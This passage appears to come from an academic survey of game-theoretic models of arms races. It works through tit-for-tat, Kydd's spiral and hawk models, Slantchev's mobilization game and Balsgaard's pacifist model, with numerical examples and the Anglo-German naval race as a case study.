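The ranks in the table can serve as yearly payoffs, with δ as the weight that a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. With Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, mutual restraint is worth 3 a year. A state that cheats and keeps arming gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, a weighted average of 4(1 − δ) + 2δ. Restraint is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. (Cheating every other year gives the same threshold.) In Deadlock, no value of δ would make restraint as good as arming, because a permanent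 race is worth 3 a year and permanent restraint only 2.

This calculation assumes that each side sees the other's moves correctly. Suppose two states both play tit-for-tat and one mistakes restraint for arming. It arms in reply, its rival copies that move the following year, and the two then take turns arming. A second mistake can either start a full arms race or restore mutual restraint. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the pair will in the long run spend a quarter of the time in each of the four outcomes, and each state's average payoff will fall from 3 to 2.5. Rarer mistakes take longer to produce this result but do not change it.

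A bias towards suspicion does more damage. If states sometimes mistake restraint for arming but never the reverse, nothing can end a race once both are arming. With a 5% chance of such a mistake each year, two states that start at peace will be in a permanent race after about 30 years on average. Each would be strictly reciprocating and would see its rival arm every year. An observer who did not know about the original mistake could take either for a state in Deadlock.

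More forgiving strategies reduce the problem. In a passage that Downs and colleagues cite, Axelrod suggests answering an offense with slightly less than equal retaliation, so that quarrels fade. If each state in the previous example ignored a quarter of the arming it saw, each would hold back about 87% of the time in the long run, and both would hold back at the same time about 76% of the time. But against a rival that always arms, the forgiving state would leave itself exposed one year in four.

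Downs and Rocke simulate an arms race in which states choose how much to add to their arsenals, not just whether to arm. The cost of an increase rises with the square of its size, because industry and politics make very large jumps difficult. Both sides start by building at the rate that would be best for each if its choice had no effect on the other. One state then considers a cooperative gesture, a smaller increase than usual, without knowing which of three strategies its rival is following. A reciprocal rival copies the gesture, a cautious one responds with a smaller gesture, and one in Deadlock continues as before.

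For example, suppose that both states have been adding 10 missiles a year and one of them cuts back to 4. The next year, a reciprocal rival adds 4, a cautious rival adds 7 and a rival in Deadlock adds 10. With exact intelligence, the first state could identify its rival's strategy at once. If its estimates may be wrong by 3 missiles in either direction, an estimate of 7 is consistent with all three strategies. If it habitually overestimates by 3, it will count a cautious rival's 7 missiles as 10 and conclude that the rival has not responded. Downs and Rocke include a bias in their simulation. They write that a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible and that anything smaller would have been "historically naive".

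Downs, Rocke and Siverson then calculate how seven possible strategies would perform against each of the rival's three, and weight the results by the probability of each rival strategy. The best choice therefore depends on the state's beliefs before it moves. Small doubts need not rule out a gesture. For example, if a gesture would lose 1 against a rival in Deadlock and gain 4 against a reciprocal one, it is worth making whenever the chance of reciprocity is above one in five.

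The simulation fixes the rival's strategy in advance. It therefore leaves out one of the main reasons to distrust a friendly reply, which is that a greedy state may imitate a cautious one to attract further concessions. Evangelista objects that tit-for-tat treats the state as a single actor and ignores domestic pressure to arm. Oye similarly notes that arms suppliers and defense planners tend to resist canceling a weapon even when the rival's behavior warrants it. An observer might then see a government fail to reciprocate even though its leaders wanted to.

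### Whether the exploited side can retaliate

Downs and Rocke expanded their work into a book, *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). Fearon groups it with studies that model arms control as cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and he rejects that approach to preventing buildups. Such models assume that the victim of cheating will always be able to retaliate on the same terms. But a state that builds in secret may use its advantage to attack and conquer its rival, which could then no longer retaliate.

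In his own model, each of two states can add one unit of arms per period and then decide whether to attack. If an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's forces to win, two states with 2 units each are not safe, because either could build a third and conquer the other. At 3 units each, a state that added a fourth would have only 4 against 3, too few to win. The states therefore build up to 3 as long as they value conquest enough and the race does not cost too much. No agreement can hold them below that level, although both would be better off with fewer weapons.

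The earlier payoffs show how much this weakens tit-for-tat. If w is the probability that a year of undetected cheating leads to a decisive victory, and the winner then gets 4 every year, the average payoff from cheating becomes 4(1 − δ) + δ(2 + 2w). Restraint is at least as good only if δ(1 − w) is 0.5 or more. When δ is 0.9, this requires w to be no higher than about 0.44. If w is above 0.5, restraint fails however patient the states are.

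The objection is therefore strongest where a short lead can win a war. Oye had already drawn a similar distinction between surprise attacks when offense has the advantage, which resemble a game played once, and changes in military budgets, which resemble a repeated game because one year's spending usually leaves the next year's options much the same. States can also divide a large reduction into small steps so that cheating on any one step gains little. And a country whose nuclear forces could survive an attack could still punish a rival that had cheated for years.

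Fearon himself acknowledges that real states hardly ever start with no arms. He suggests that arms control may work by improving monitoring, so that a cheater has less time to build before its rival responds. It may also help states reduce high levels of arms. Suppose that two states have 4 units each when a change in technology or ambitions makes 3 each stable. If a state with 3 units would still risk attack by one with 4, neither can safely cut alone. But if weapons are costly to maintain, both would gain by cutting together.

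Past arms races are less useful for estimating w than the number of peaceful ones might suggest. Downs and colleagues chose their examples from races without war, which excluded any case in which one side fell behind and was conquered. They mention research by Michael Wallace that found a close connection between arms races and war, and later work that cast serious doubt on that connection. Even Huntington's list depends on when one considers a race to have ended. It ends the race between Britain and Germany in 1912, two years before they went to war.

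## Kydd's spiral model and the buildup as rational evidence of greed

Downs, Rocke and Siverson showed how uncertainty about preferences can keep an arms race going, but they did not work out what each side should believe after seeing the other arm. The political scientist Andrew Kydd did so in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) write that, to their knowledge, this was the first formal treatment of incomplete information in the security dilemma. Other writers had often blamed psychological bias for governments' growing suspicion of each other with every new weapon. Kydd found that unbiased governments should react in much the same way, because greedy states build more often than security seekers.

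Not everyone would call the result a spiral model. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) reserve that name for conflicts driven by misperception, and use "security dilemma" for tragic spirals caused by competition for security. Kydd's game has some of both, because his states may receive false information about each other but reason correctly from the information they have.

### The game

Chance first makes each of two states either greedy or a security seeker, and each learns only its own type. Each then receives a private message about the other's type, which reads either "greedy" or "security seeker" and is wrong with probability e, which is less than one half. Kydd thinks of the message as intelligence that a state gathers for itself, which the rival does not send and cannot see. A state is fearful if its message reads "greedy" and trusting if it reads "security seeker". Either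 type of state can be fearful or trusting, so each side may be in any of four conditions.

The two states then play two rounds. In the first, each decides whether to build and can also attack. In the second, each can attack but not build, because the game ends before new weapons could be used. Between the rounds, each state sees whether the other has built and revises its belief about the other's type.

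The game is too short for states to restrain each other by threatening to retaliate in later years, as in tit-for-tat. A security seeker holds back only if it thinks its rival is probably harmless or wants its rival to think the same of it.

In Kydd's model, striking first brings an advantage, so a security seeker that expects an attack would rather start the war than wait for it. Without that advantage, two security seekers would have no reason to fight, because each could safely wait to see whether the other attacked.

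### Why the rival's fear matters

States in Kydd's model are uncertain about their rival's motives and about what the rival believes their own motives are. The spiral requires this second uncertainty, though it complicates the mathematics.

Suppose all security seekers held the same belief about their rivals and therefore acted alike. If they all built, the result would be pooling, and a buildup would make nobody more suspicious. If none built, no security seeker would ever come under suspicion. Two harmless states would not arm and frighten each other in either case. For that to happen, some security seekers must build while others do not. The private messages create this difference by making some fearful and others trusting.

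An observer who sees a buildup therefore has to estimate how likely it is that a harmless rival would be afraid. This estimate depends on the observer's own type. A security seeker expects a harmless rival to be fearful only with probability e, the chance that the rival received an inaccurate message about it. A greedy state puts the probability at 1 − e, because an accurate message would give the rival reason to fear it.

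A state that has done nothing to cause fear therefore finds fear a less convincing excuse for another state's buildup. Dean Acheson reasoned similarly about the NATO treaty. In Kydd's game, this reasoning is wrong only if it treats e as zero.

### How suspicion grows without bias

In what Kydd calls the spiral equilibrium, greedy states build, fearful security seekers build, and trusting security seekers do not. The probability that a greedy state builds is then 1. To an observer that is itself a security seeker, the probability that another security seeker builds is e. By the formula in the first section, a buildup changes q to

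q / (q + (1 − q)e).

For example, suppose that one state in ten is greedy and one message in five is wrong. A state receives a correct "greedy" message with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and a false one with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so a fearful state has a q of 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. A trusting state has a q of about 0.03. The table shows what each should believe after the first round.

| Observer | q before the rival's move | q after a buildup, if the observer is a security seeker | q after a buildup, if the observer is greedy | q after no buildup |
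|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Fearful | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0 |

Suppose also that a security seeker strikes first only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above one third. Two security seekers that have both received false messages start with q at 0.31, so neither would attack. Each builds as a precaution, sees the other build, and raises q to 0.69. Both now prefer to strike first, although neither wants anything the other has and both have reasoned correctly.

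If only one state receives a false message, the outcome is better. The trusting state does not build, which proves to its fearful rival that it is a security seeker. The rival's q falls to zero, a kind of change Kydd calls a downward spiral. The trusting state becomes more suspicious because its rival has built, but with q at 0.12 it still has no reason to attack.

Better intelligence makes these false alarms rarer but more severe, because a security seeker that sees its rival build up finds it harder to believe that the rival has been misinformed about it. If e is the share of messages that are wrong, a buildup multiplies the security seeker's odds that its rival is greedy (the ratio of q to 1 − q) by 1/e. This factor is 5 when one message in five is wrong and 20 when one in twenty is.

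Beliefs can also polarise. The trusting and fearful security seekers in the table see the same buildup and apply the same rule, yet the gap between their beliefs widens from 0.28 to 0.57. Hawks and doves who disagree more after a rival's naval program than before it may therefore all be reasoning correctly from different starting points. Kydd also finds polarisation in a variant where fearful greedy states attack in the first round. But the gap narrows if the fearful observer is already almost certain that the rival is greedy, because a buildup then barely changes its belief and moves the trusting observer's belief closer to it.

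### When fearful security seekers hold back

In another equilibrium, even fearful security seekers refrain from building. Only greedy states build, so the first round reveals every state's type.

A simplified set of payoffs, which are illustrative and not Kydd's, shows how both equilibria can exist. Building lowers a security seeker's payoff by 1. A war lowers it by 10 if the state has not built and by 4 if it has. Greedy states always build and attack.

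In the spiral equilibrium, a fearful security seeker builds because doing so lowers its expected loss. If it builds, it will fight a greedy rival (probability 0.31) or a harmless rival that is also fearful (0.69 × 0.2, or about 0.14), so its expected loss is 1 + 4 × 0.45, or about 2.8. If it does not build, it calms any harmless rival and fights only a greedy one, so its expected loss is 10 × 0.31, or about 3.1.

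Now suppose that everyone expects only greedy states to build. A security seeker that builds will look greedy to a harmless rival, which will strike first. Building now leads to war with either type of rival, for a loss of 1 + 4 = 5, while the loss from holding back is still about 3.1. The security seeker therefore holds back, although its information and enemies are the same as before.

Changing one feature of this example at a time shows which states are likelier to refrain.

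| Case | Cost of building | Loss from war without building | Loss from war after building | Fearful security seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 10 | 4 | Build or hold back, depending on what rivals expect |
| Stronger state | 1 | 10 | 1 | Build |
| Weaker state | 1 | 10 | 7 | Hold back |
| More expensive arms | 2 | 10 | 4 | Hold back |
| More destructive war | 1 | 15 | 9 | Hold back |

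The pattern matches Kydd's conclusion about weak states and states that face expensive arms races and destructive wars. Weapons would do little to save a weak state, so it gives up little protection by going without them. When arms are expensive, a state saves more by not building them. A more destructive war makes it worse to provoke a rival that would otherwise have left the state alone.

Restraint is informative only if a greedy state in the same position would have armed. If a country is so weak that even a government eager for conquest would not bother to arm, its neighbors learn nothing about its aims from its small army. Kydd similarly argues that a greedy state will also make a concession that has no military value, so a persuasive concession has to carry some risk without being ruinous. His later reassurance game, which has two rounds of cooperation, develops this idea.

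The idea of costly signals is older than Kydd's game. *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (Walt 1999), an attack on formal methods in security studies, traces it to a 1970 book by Jervis, who called behavior too important or costly for a deceiver to imitate an "index". Kydd answers that earlier discussions of reassurance, including one of his own, had described such signals without formally demonstrating that they could work.

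Great powers may seldom be able to send such signals. Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it nearly always makes them compete for the means to security. The stronger state in the table behaves as he would expect, keeping its weapons because they protect it too well to give up. If nearly all great powers are in the same position, their buildups are weak evidence of greed, and observers will rarely see the restraint that would reveal a security seeker.

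### The Anglo-German naval race

Kydd's historical case is the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. Germany passed its first navy law in 1898 under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. Fresh Writing's *The Security Dilemma and the Causes of World War I*, a student essay, quotes the British admiral Sir John Fisher as saying in 1906 that Germany kept its whole fleet within a few hours of England, so Britain had to keep one twice as powerful within a few hours of Germany. Britain's annual naval spending rose by £18.25 million, or almost 70%, between 1907 and 1914.

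Several parts of the story resemble the game. German leaders had their own fear of a first strike, which the historian Jonathan Steinberg called the Copenhagen complex. In 1807 the Royal Navy had bombarded Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet, and Germans worried that it would do the same to their new ships. A British government that knew it had no such plan would have doubted that this fear was real, and so would have seen more ambition in the German program.

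British opinion also divided. The naval scare of 1909 led to a showdown over naval spending within the governing Liberal Party. Both camps saw the same German shipbuilding, like the trusting and fearful observers in Kydd's model. This split does not show that either camp was reasoning by Bayes' rule, since party loyalty and the cost of social programs could also have divided the Liberals.

Talk did not help settle the matter. In 1907 the kaiser gave an interview, later printed in the *Daily Telegraph*, in which he claimed to have given Britain its winning strategy in the Boer War and said Germany was building its navy against the Japanese. The interview worsened relations with Britain and caused a political crisis in Germany.

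Historians disagree about what Germany wanted. Fritz Fischer argued that its leaders pursued expansion and were willing to risk a major war for it, while Gerhard Ritter, one of his main critics, rejected much of this account. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* cites both men and acknowledges that many historians see aggressive motives among the continental powers. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky report that many scholars, such as Christopher Clark, believe no European leader truly wanted a major war. Tirpitz warned in 1912 that the Entente between Britain and France was in effect an offensive alliance. He may have said this out of fear or to get money for more ships.

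Kydd's game cannot settle the dispute, because in it both countries can build and Britain can grow more suspicious whether Germany is greedy or a security seeker. The Fresh Writing essay treats the action and reaction as evidence of a security dilemma, but concedes that Germany was unhappy with British naval dominance and so was not a status quo power. Neither point shows which type Germany was, since a state that resents another's dominance might want conquests or might feel exposed.

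The game also fits the British side of the case less well. In the spiral equilibrium, a trusting security seeker does not build. But Britain would have wanted a large fleet to protect its shipping even if it had trusted Germany, so the Germans should have learned little about British aims from its shipbuilding. Germany relied mainly on its army for survival and had more freedom to do without a battle fleet, so building an expensive one was stronger evidence of greed.

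Acharya and Ramsay think models like Kydd's suit the Second World War, in which Germany was openly dissatisfied. They doubt that uncertainty about motives was the main problem in 1914 and think the relevant uncertainty then concerned military technology. In their model, each country privately estimates whether attack has the advantage over defense. If attack has the advantage, each country does best to defect, for example by arming, whatever the other does. Otherwise, both prefer mutual cooperation to any other outcome.

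A country whose estimate is only slightly reassuring knows that its rival may have received a worse one, so it defects as a precaution. A country with a somewhat better estimate expects this and defects too, and the same reasoning applies in turn to even the most reassuring estimates. If a country loses enough by cooperating alone, no country ever cooperates, even when both are certain that both are trustworthy. The model contains no greedy states, so a buildup in it would be evidence of doubt about the military situation and about the other side's doubts. An observer who raised q in response would be misreading the buildup.

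### The 2005 restatement

Kydd extended the argument in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (Kydd 2007), first published in 2005. In the book's version of the spiral game, states again receive private messages about each other's types, but they then choose once, simultaneously, between cooperation and conflict, so they learn only from the messages. The 1997 game is therefore the better guide to what a buildup reveals, because in that game states also learn from each other's weapons.

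Kydd's main claim about spirals in the book is that tragic ones, in which both sides are security seekers, are probably a small share of observed conflicts, especially when information is good. The earlier example gives a similar result for arms races. With one state in ten greedy and one message in five wrong, both states build in about 19% of pairs, and about a sixth of those races are between two security seekers. If only one message in ten is wrong, about 4% of races are between two security seekers. Two security seekers race only if both receive false messages, while a greedy state and a security seeker race whenever the security seeker's message is right.

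Tragic races would not become the norm if greedy states were very rare, because a rational state fears others enough to start a race only when a reasonable number of states are greedy. If one state in a hundred were greedy, a false message would raise q to only about 0.04, and building would not be worthwhile at the payoffs in the original example.

Kydd applied this reasoning to the early Cold War and concluded that most of the mistrust between the two sides was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. This contradicts a common view that both sides were willing to compromise but failed because they mistrusted each other.

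Reviewers welcomed the precision that the models brought to old arguments but questioned how well they supported the book's history. In the models, stronger states are more likely to be expansionist. The United States was by far the stronger power in 1945, so it should have been more dangerous than the Soviet Union, which is the opposite of Kydd's conclusion. Reviewers also noted that nearly any behavior fits some equilibrium, so a match between an equilibrium and the record is weak evidence for the theory. Most of the book's games also end before states can act on what they have learned from each other's choices, so a state cannot bluff or probe its rival.

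Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute the claim that tragic spirals are rare. In their repeated game, two states take turns moving first, and the second mover sometimes mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one. If both sides can see the mistake, two normal states eventually learn each other's types and settle into peace. If only the second mover knows what it saw, the first mover cannot tell whether later hostility comes from a bad type or from a normal state that misread an earlier move, and conflict can become permanent. Tragic conflict remains a substantial possibility even as the probability of a mistake on any one move approaches zero, because a long relationship has many moves on which a mistake could occur.

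This weakens Kydd's conclusion for rivals that face each other for decades and cannot tell how their actions look to their rivals. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that each state cares only about the current round, so their states never accept a present risk to test or reassure a rival. A government that did so might escape some of these traps.

### What the game leaves out

Fearon observes that Kydd's models allow only one round of arming, which makes them unsuitable for studying how arms races develop. Britain and Germany, for example, voted on new ships year after year, and each could learn from whether the other sped up, slowed down or stopped. In Kydd's game, a state either builds or does not, so an observer cannot distinguish a modest program, enough for defense, from one large enough for conquest.

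The game also treats greedy states crudely, since they build whether they are fearful or trusting. In Glaser's account, a greedy state that also feels insecure might have built less if its rival had reassured it. In Kydd's spiral equilibrium, reassurance can affect whether a security seeker builds, but not whether a greedy state does.

A more basic difficulty is that the meaning of a buildup depends on which equilibrium the states are in. Walt complains that many formal models have several equilibria and offer little guidance on which will occur. He also lists Kydd's article among works that contain no empirical evidence. That is harsh, since the article discusses the naval race, but it does so to illustrate the model rather than test it.

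In the original example, a fearful security seeker starts with a probability, q, of 0.31 that the other state is greedy. After the other state builds up, it should raise q to 0.69 if fearful security seekers also build and to 1 if only greedy states do. Both equilibria are possible at the same payoffs, so a government could know the costs of arms and war exactly and still not know how far to raise q. Fearon has since identified conditions under which greedy states and security seekers arm alike, and the same buildup would then leave q at 0.31.

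## The deterrence view, in which a buildup tests capacity and resolve

In Kydd's spiral game, a government that sees a buildup revises its view of what its rival wants, but hawks usually think they already know. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American advocacy institute, attributes the arms of America's rivals mainly to hostile political goals and argues that those countries use arms control to gain advantages over the United States. A buildup barely changes the view of someone this sure. If q, the probability that the rival is greedy, is already 0.95 and greedy states are 1.5 times as likely to build as security seekers, a buildup raises q only to about 0.97.

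If held as a fixed belief, this view is open to Jervis's complaint that whatever a rival does will seem to confirm it. But the hawkish argument doesn't require certainty about the rival's character. It requires only a real dispute, in which two states know they want the same territory or influence but don't know which of them would prevail if they pressed their claims. Talk can't settle this, because each has reason to exaggerate its strength, and war would settle it but do great damage. An arms race is a less destructive test, since each side has to show what it can produce and afford. On this argument, a state that holds back may lead its rival to underestimate it and demand more than the state will give up. A treaty that froze both arsenals would resolve neither the dispute nor the doubt about who is stronger.

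### Kydd's hawk model

Kydd (2000) put this argument into a formal model in *Arms races and arms control*, three years after his spiral game. He lists three major theories of arms races in postwar American social science (the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the spiral model and the deterrence model) and notes that game theorists had studied the third least. In his model, an arms race arises when two states have a conflict of interest and there is uncertainty about whether at least one of them can bear the strain of higher military spending.

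A small bargaining game shows why. Its moves and payoffs are illustrative, not Kydd's. Countries A and B dispute a territory worth 10 to each, and war would reduce each country's payoff by 2. B's economy is robust with probability 0.3 and strained with probability 0.7, and only B knows which. B would win a war with probability 0.7 if its economy is robust and 0.3 if it is strained. A makes a final offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

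A robust B expects 7 − 2 = 5 from war and will accept nothing less, while a strained B will accept 1. If A offers 5, it keeps 5 for certain. If it offers 1, it keeps 9 when B is strained and gets 1 from war when B is robust, for an average of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6. A therefore makes the low offer and runs a 30% risk of war.

Now suppose A first builds up its forces, which lowers its payoff by 1. A robust B can match the buildup for the same loss, keeping the odds of victory unchanged, but a strained B cannot. If either kind of B fails to match, its chance of winning falls by 0.2. A robust B does better by matching (5 − 1 = 4) than by falling behind and fighting (5 − 2 = 3), so A learns B's condition from its response and makes an offer that B will accept.

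| | No race | Race |
|---|---|---|
| A's average payoff | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Payoff of a robust B | 5 | 4 |
| Payoff of a strained B | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of war | 30% | 0 |

A starts the race because it benefits from finding out how strong B is. B would be better off under a treaty banning the buildup whether its economy was robust or strained, so A learns nothing from B's willingness to sign one. A would refuse the treaty anyway.

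### Which hawkish claims the model supports

Kydd concludes that his model supports two common criticisms of arms control. The first is that agreements are hard to reach when a dispute involves uncertainty that could lead to war. The second is that arms races, although they occur in times of tension, do not necessarily make war more likely and may make it less likely by reducing uncertainty about relative power. In an earlier model, presented in *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988), arms races are also neither necessary nor sufficient for war, and the absence of a race can sometimes lead to violence.

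A race may reduce the risk of war, but hawks often make the stronger claim that it prevents war. In the bargaining example, even the weaker claim depends on the assumptions about B. Suppose that a strained B could keep up by borrowing, at a cost of less than 5. If keeping up would earn it the offer meant for a robust country, it would borrow and bluff, and A could no longer take a matching buildup as proof of strength. Or suppose that B is robust with probability 0.6. A would then offer 5 even without a race, and there would be no war to prevent. A would still build, because a race would give it an average of 6, and the only effect would be to get A better terms at B's expense. Even in the original example, the race costs the two countries together 1.3 on average, slightly more than the 1.2 that they would expect to lose through war.

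The argument also does not support racing against every hostile state. If each side already has a good idea of what the other can afford, a buildup has little left to test. Nor is the argument a reason to think a rival is greedy because it races, since the calculation in the example does not depend on why A wants the territory.

Fearon's objection that the spiral game has only one round of arming also applies to the hawk model, and seems more serious here. The strain of taxes and debt builds up over years, so a state should learn most about a rival's endurance late in a race, which a single round leaves out. The Anglo-German naval race could be read this way. A German observing the Liberal Party's quarrel in 1909 might have hoped that Britain would tire of paying for battleships. The steep increase in British naval spending up to 1914 was strong evidence that Britain would not, whatever the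 increase suggested about its aims.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give another reason for its rarity, which does not depend on uncertainty about either state's economy. They argue that inspectors who can find forbidden weapons can also find targets and weak points. An agreement must make a state's arming visible enough to satisfy its rival without making that state easier to defeat, and often no level of inspection does both. Fear of cheating alone is not enough to explain the rarity of arms control, because enough inspection would let each state verify the other's compliance without trusting it or knowing whether it was greedy.

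Coe and Vaynman trace this problem through Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together these races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq, which by their account had nothing to hide, obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the wars, the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. In these cases a security seeker with an exposed military would also have refused inspection, so a refusal is weaker evidence of bad faith than hawks tend to assume and should raise q by less.

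### Slantchev's model of mobilization

A state that is able to arm may not be willing to fight. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2004; final version 2005) models this willingness in a crisis where states mobilize, or prepare forces for use.

Earlier theorists separated two ways of making a threat believable. A state can sink costs, by spending money it will not get back, or tie its hands, by making it more painful to back down later. Fearon argued in 1994 that the money spent on mobilization is too small to prove much, and that leaders show resolve by staking their reputations at home. Slantchev replies that mobilization both sinks costs and ties hands, because the troops it pays for make victory more likely and so give the state more reason to carry out its threat. Dictators can mobilize as well as elected leaders can, so he doubts that democracies have any special advantage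 in showing resolve.

A defender holds a territory, and everyone knows what it is worth to him. A challenger may want it, and only she knows how much. The defender first decides how much to spend on forces. The challenger sees this and either leaves him alone or mobilizes her own forces. If she mobilizes, he can give up the territory, attack, or stand firm. If he stands firm, she either backs down or attacks. Each side's chance of winning a war depends on its share of the total forces, with a small adjustment for any advantage in striking first or waiting.

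At the last step, the challenger has already paid for her forces, so their cost no longer affects her decision. She attacks if

pv ≥ c,

where p is her chance of winning, v is the value of the territory to her and c is her cost of fighting. A larger mobilization raises p, so a challenger who would have backed down with a small force may attack with a large one.

In one of Slantchev's numerical examples, the territory is worth 0.6 to the defender and anything from 0 to 1 to the challenger, with every value equally likely. War would cost the defender 0.2 and the challenger 0.35. The defender spends only 0.07 on arms. If the challenger spent the same, she would have about an even chance of winning and would attack only if the territory were worth at least 0.70 to her. If she spends 0.33, her chance rises to about 82%, and she will attack if the territory is worth at least 0.42 to her.

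In equilibrium, every challenger who values the territory at 0.33 or more spends exactly 0.33, and the defender gives in. Challengers with values between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing, since they would back down if he stood firm, but he never does, so their bluffs go undetected. He knows that about 13% of the challengers who mobilize are bluffers. Standing firm would gain him 0.6 against a bluffer and lose him about 0.09 against any of the other 87%, so his expected gain from it is about zero.

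Bluffing does not survive in equilibrium when a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands, at least once modelers rule out implausible beliefs. It survives here because the defender saves money with a small force and accepts that a bluffer may exploit it. He accepts this risk because fighting would do this challenger a lot of harm, which makes her less dangerous. He could eliminate the bluffers by spending about 0.28, but that is more than eliminating them is worth to him.

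### Why a smaller buildup can be the more dangerous one

Slantchev's second example changes only the challenger's cost of war, from 0.35 to 0.01. The defender now spends 0.25 on mobilization. A challenger who values the territory at less than 0.36 leaves the defender alone. One who values it at 0.55 or more spends 0.50, and the defender gives in. A challenger whose valuation falls between these levels spends only about 0.05 to 0.12, which is too little to make the defender yield, so they go to war.

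For instance, a challenger who values the territory at 0.5 would have to spend about 0.50, all that it is worth to her, to frighten the defender into yielding. She instead spends about 0.10 and fights with a 29% chance of winning, which is worthwhile because her cost of war is so low. The defender can infer her exact valuation from the size of her force, but by then he has already spent 0.25. Had he known her valuation at the start, he would have spent 0.37 and deterred her. His 0.25 is too little to deter her but enough to make frightening him into yielding not worthwhile, so they fight even though no uncertainty remains between them.

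In this example a large mobilization ends in peace and a small one in war. The Russian statesman Count Witte, whom Slantchev quotes, thought that prudent preparation and wise policy guaranteed peace unless there were the gravest reasons for war. In the model, this holds only if one side prepares enough to make the other give way.

The defender's forces are also hard to interpret. The table adds a third case from Slantchev, in which the challenger's cost of war is 0.25.

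| Challenger's cost of war | Defender's spending | Defender keeps the territory without a fight | Defender gives it up | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 36% | 45% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | more than 99% | less than 1% | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.07 | 33% | 67% | 0 |

In every row he wants to keep a territory worth 0.6 to him, but he spends seven times as much in the second row as in the third. An observer who inferred his ambition from his spending would be wrong in every row.

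The challenger's forces reveal more about her resolve, meaning how much she will spend and risk for the territory, but they do not show why she wants it. A state may value a border province for its farmland or as a buffer against invasion, and if the value v is the same, it would mobilize the same force for either reason. Slantchev accordingly calls the challenger a potential revisionist only because she does not hold the territory, and says that the term implies nothing about how satisfied she is with the existing order.

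Unlike A and B in the earlier example, the two sides in Slantchev's game cannot split the territory once they know everything. One may object that they should be able to. He answers that some disputes leave no room for compromise, and cites the American demand in January 1991 that Iraq leave Kuwait unconditionally. Talks may also come too late. Israel struck Egypt in 1967 partly because it could not stay mobilized for long and feared a surprise attack. Slantchev leaves a fuller treatment of bargaining to later work, so his account of war applies best where the thing in dispute is hard to divide.

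### Why more pacifists can mean more arming

Hawks also hold that weakness invites aggression. In the doctoral thesis *Arms Races and War* (University of Copenhagen), Balsgaard (2016) derives a version of this claim from a game that otherwise resembles the spiral model.

Two states decide at the same time whether to build a nuclear weapon. If only one arms, it gains μ and the other loses d, which is larger than μ. Each state has a cost of arming, between 0 and 1, that its rival cannot see. A state whose cost is below μ is a hawk and would arm against an unarmed rival. A state whose cost is between μ and d would arm only if it expected its rival to. A state whose cost is above d is a pacifist and never arms, because arming would cost it more than being the only unarmed state.

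If the states choose only once and all costs are equally likely, the share of states that arm is μ/(1 − d + μ). When there are more pacifists (a lower d), fewer states arm because they have less to fear.

The result reverses when the states choose again every year and care enough about the future. In Balsgaard's equilibrium, both remain unarmed as long as neither has armed. If one arms, the other arms too and stays armed, unless it is a pacifist. A hawk that builds first therefore enjoys its advantage for one year against most rivals but forever against a pacifist. If next year's payoff counts for 90% of this year's, the permanent advantage is worth ten times as much as the brief one. The more pacifists there are, the better the gamble looks. The share c of states that arm in the first year is the smaller solution of

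δc² − (1 − (1 − δ)(d − μ))c + (1 − δd)μ = 0,

where δ is the weight on next year's payoff. The table sets μ at 0.3, so that 30% of states are hawks throughout, and δ at 0.9.

| Pacifists | States that arm if they choose once | States that arm in the first year of the repeated game | Pairs in which neither ever arms | Pairs in which only one arms | Pairs in which both end up armed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
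| 20% | 60% | 10% | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| 40% | 43% | 17% | 69% | 13% | 17% |
| 60% | 33% | 25% | 56% | 30% | 14% |

As pacifists become more common, hawks arm more often and fewer pairs of states stay at peace. Most of the change comes from one state arming while the other does nothing. Races in which both states arm first become slightly more common, then less common. The finding is therefore more about aggression than about arms races.

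In this model, a state counts as a pacifist if arming would be worse for it than being left behind, so the share of pacifists can grow only when being left behind does less harm. An increase of this kind does not cover a country whose voters turned against nuclear weapons while its neighbors stayed as dangerous as before.

Balsgaard still favors measures that build confidence between rivals and does not recommend an aggressive policy. He advises states that give up nuclear weapons to make that decision conditional on what other states do. In his model, a pacifist is safe only while its rivals are unsure that it is one. A hawk that holds back for fear of a race would arm at once if it knew the pacifist would not respond. A pacifist therefore has a reason to hide its type, unlike a security seeker in the spiral game, which wants to reveal its type.

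As evidence, Balsgaard notes that forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but there were only nine in 2015. Fear of setting off a race would explain this, but so might the non-proliferation treaty of 1968 or domestic politics, and he does not test these explanations against each other. The states in his model also cannot attack. Fearon's objection to repeated games applies here, because a state with a nuclear monopoly might prevent its rival from ever catching up.

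How much a buildup reveals about a state depends on whether the game is repeated. When 20% of states are pacifists, half of the states that arm in the one-shot game are hawks and the rest arm out of fear. In the repeated game, only hawks arm first. However, hawks in this model are the states that can arm most cheaply, and every state would gain the same amount from arming alone, so being a hawk is weaker evidence of a state's character than the word suggests.

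### What a rival wants and what it can bear

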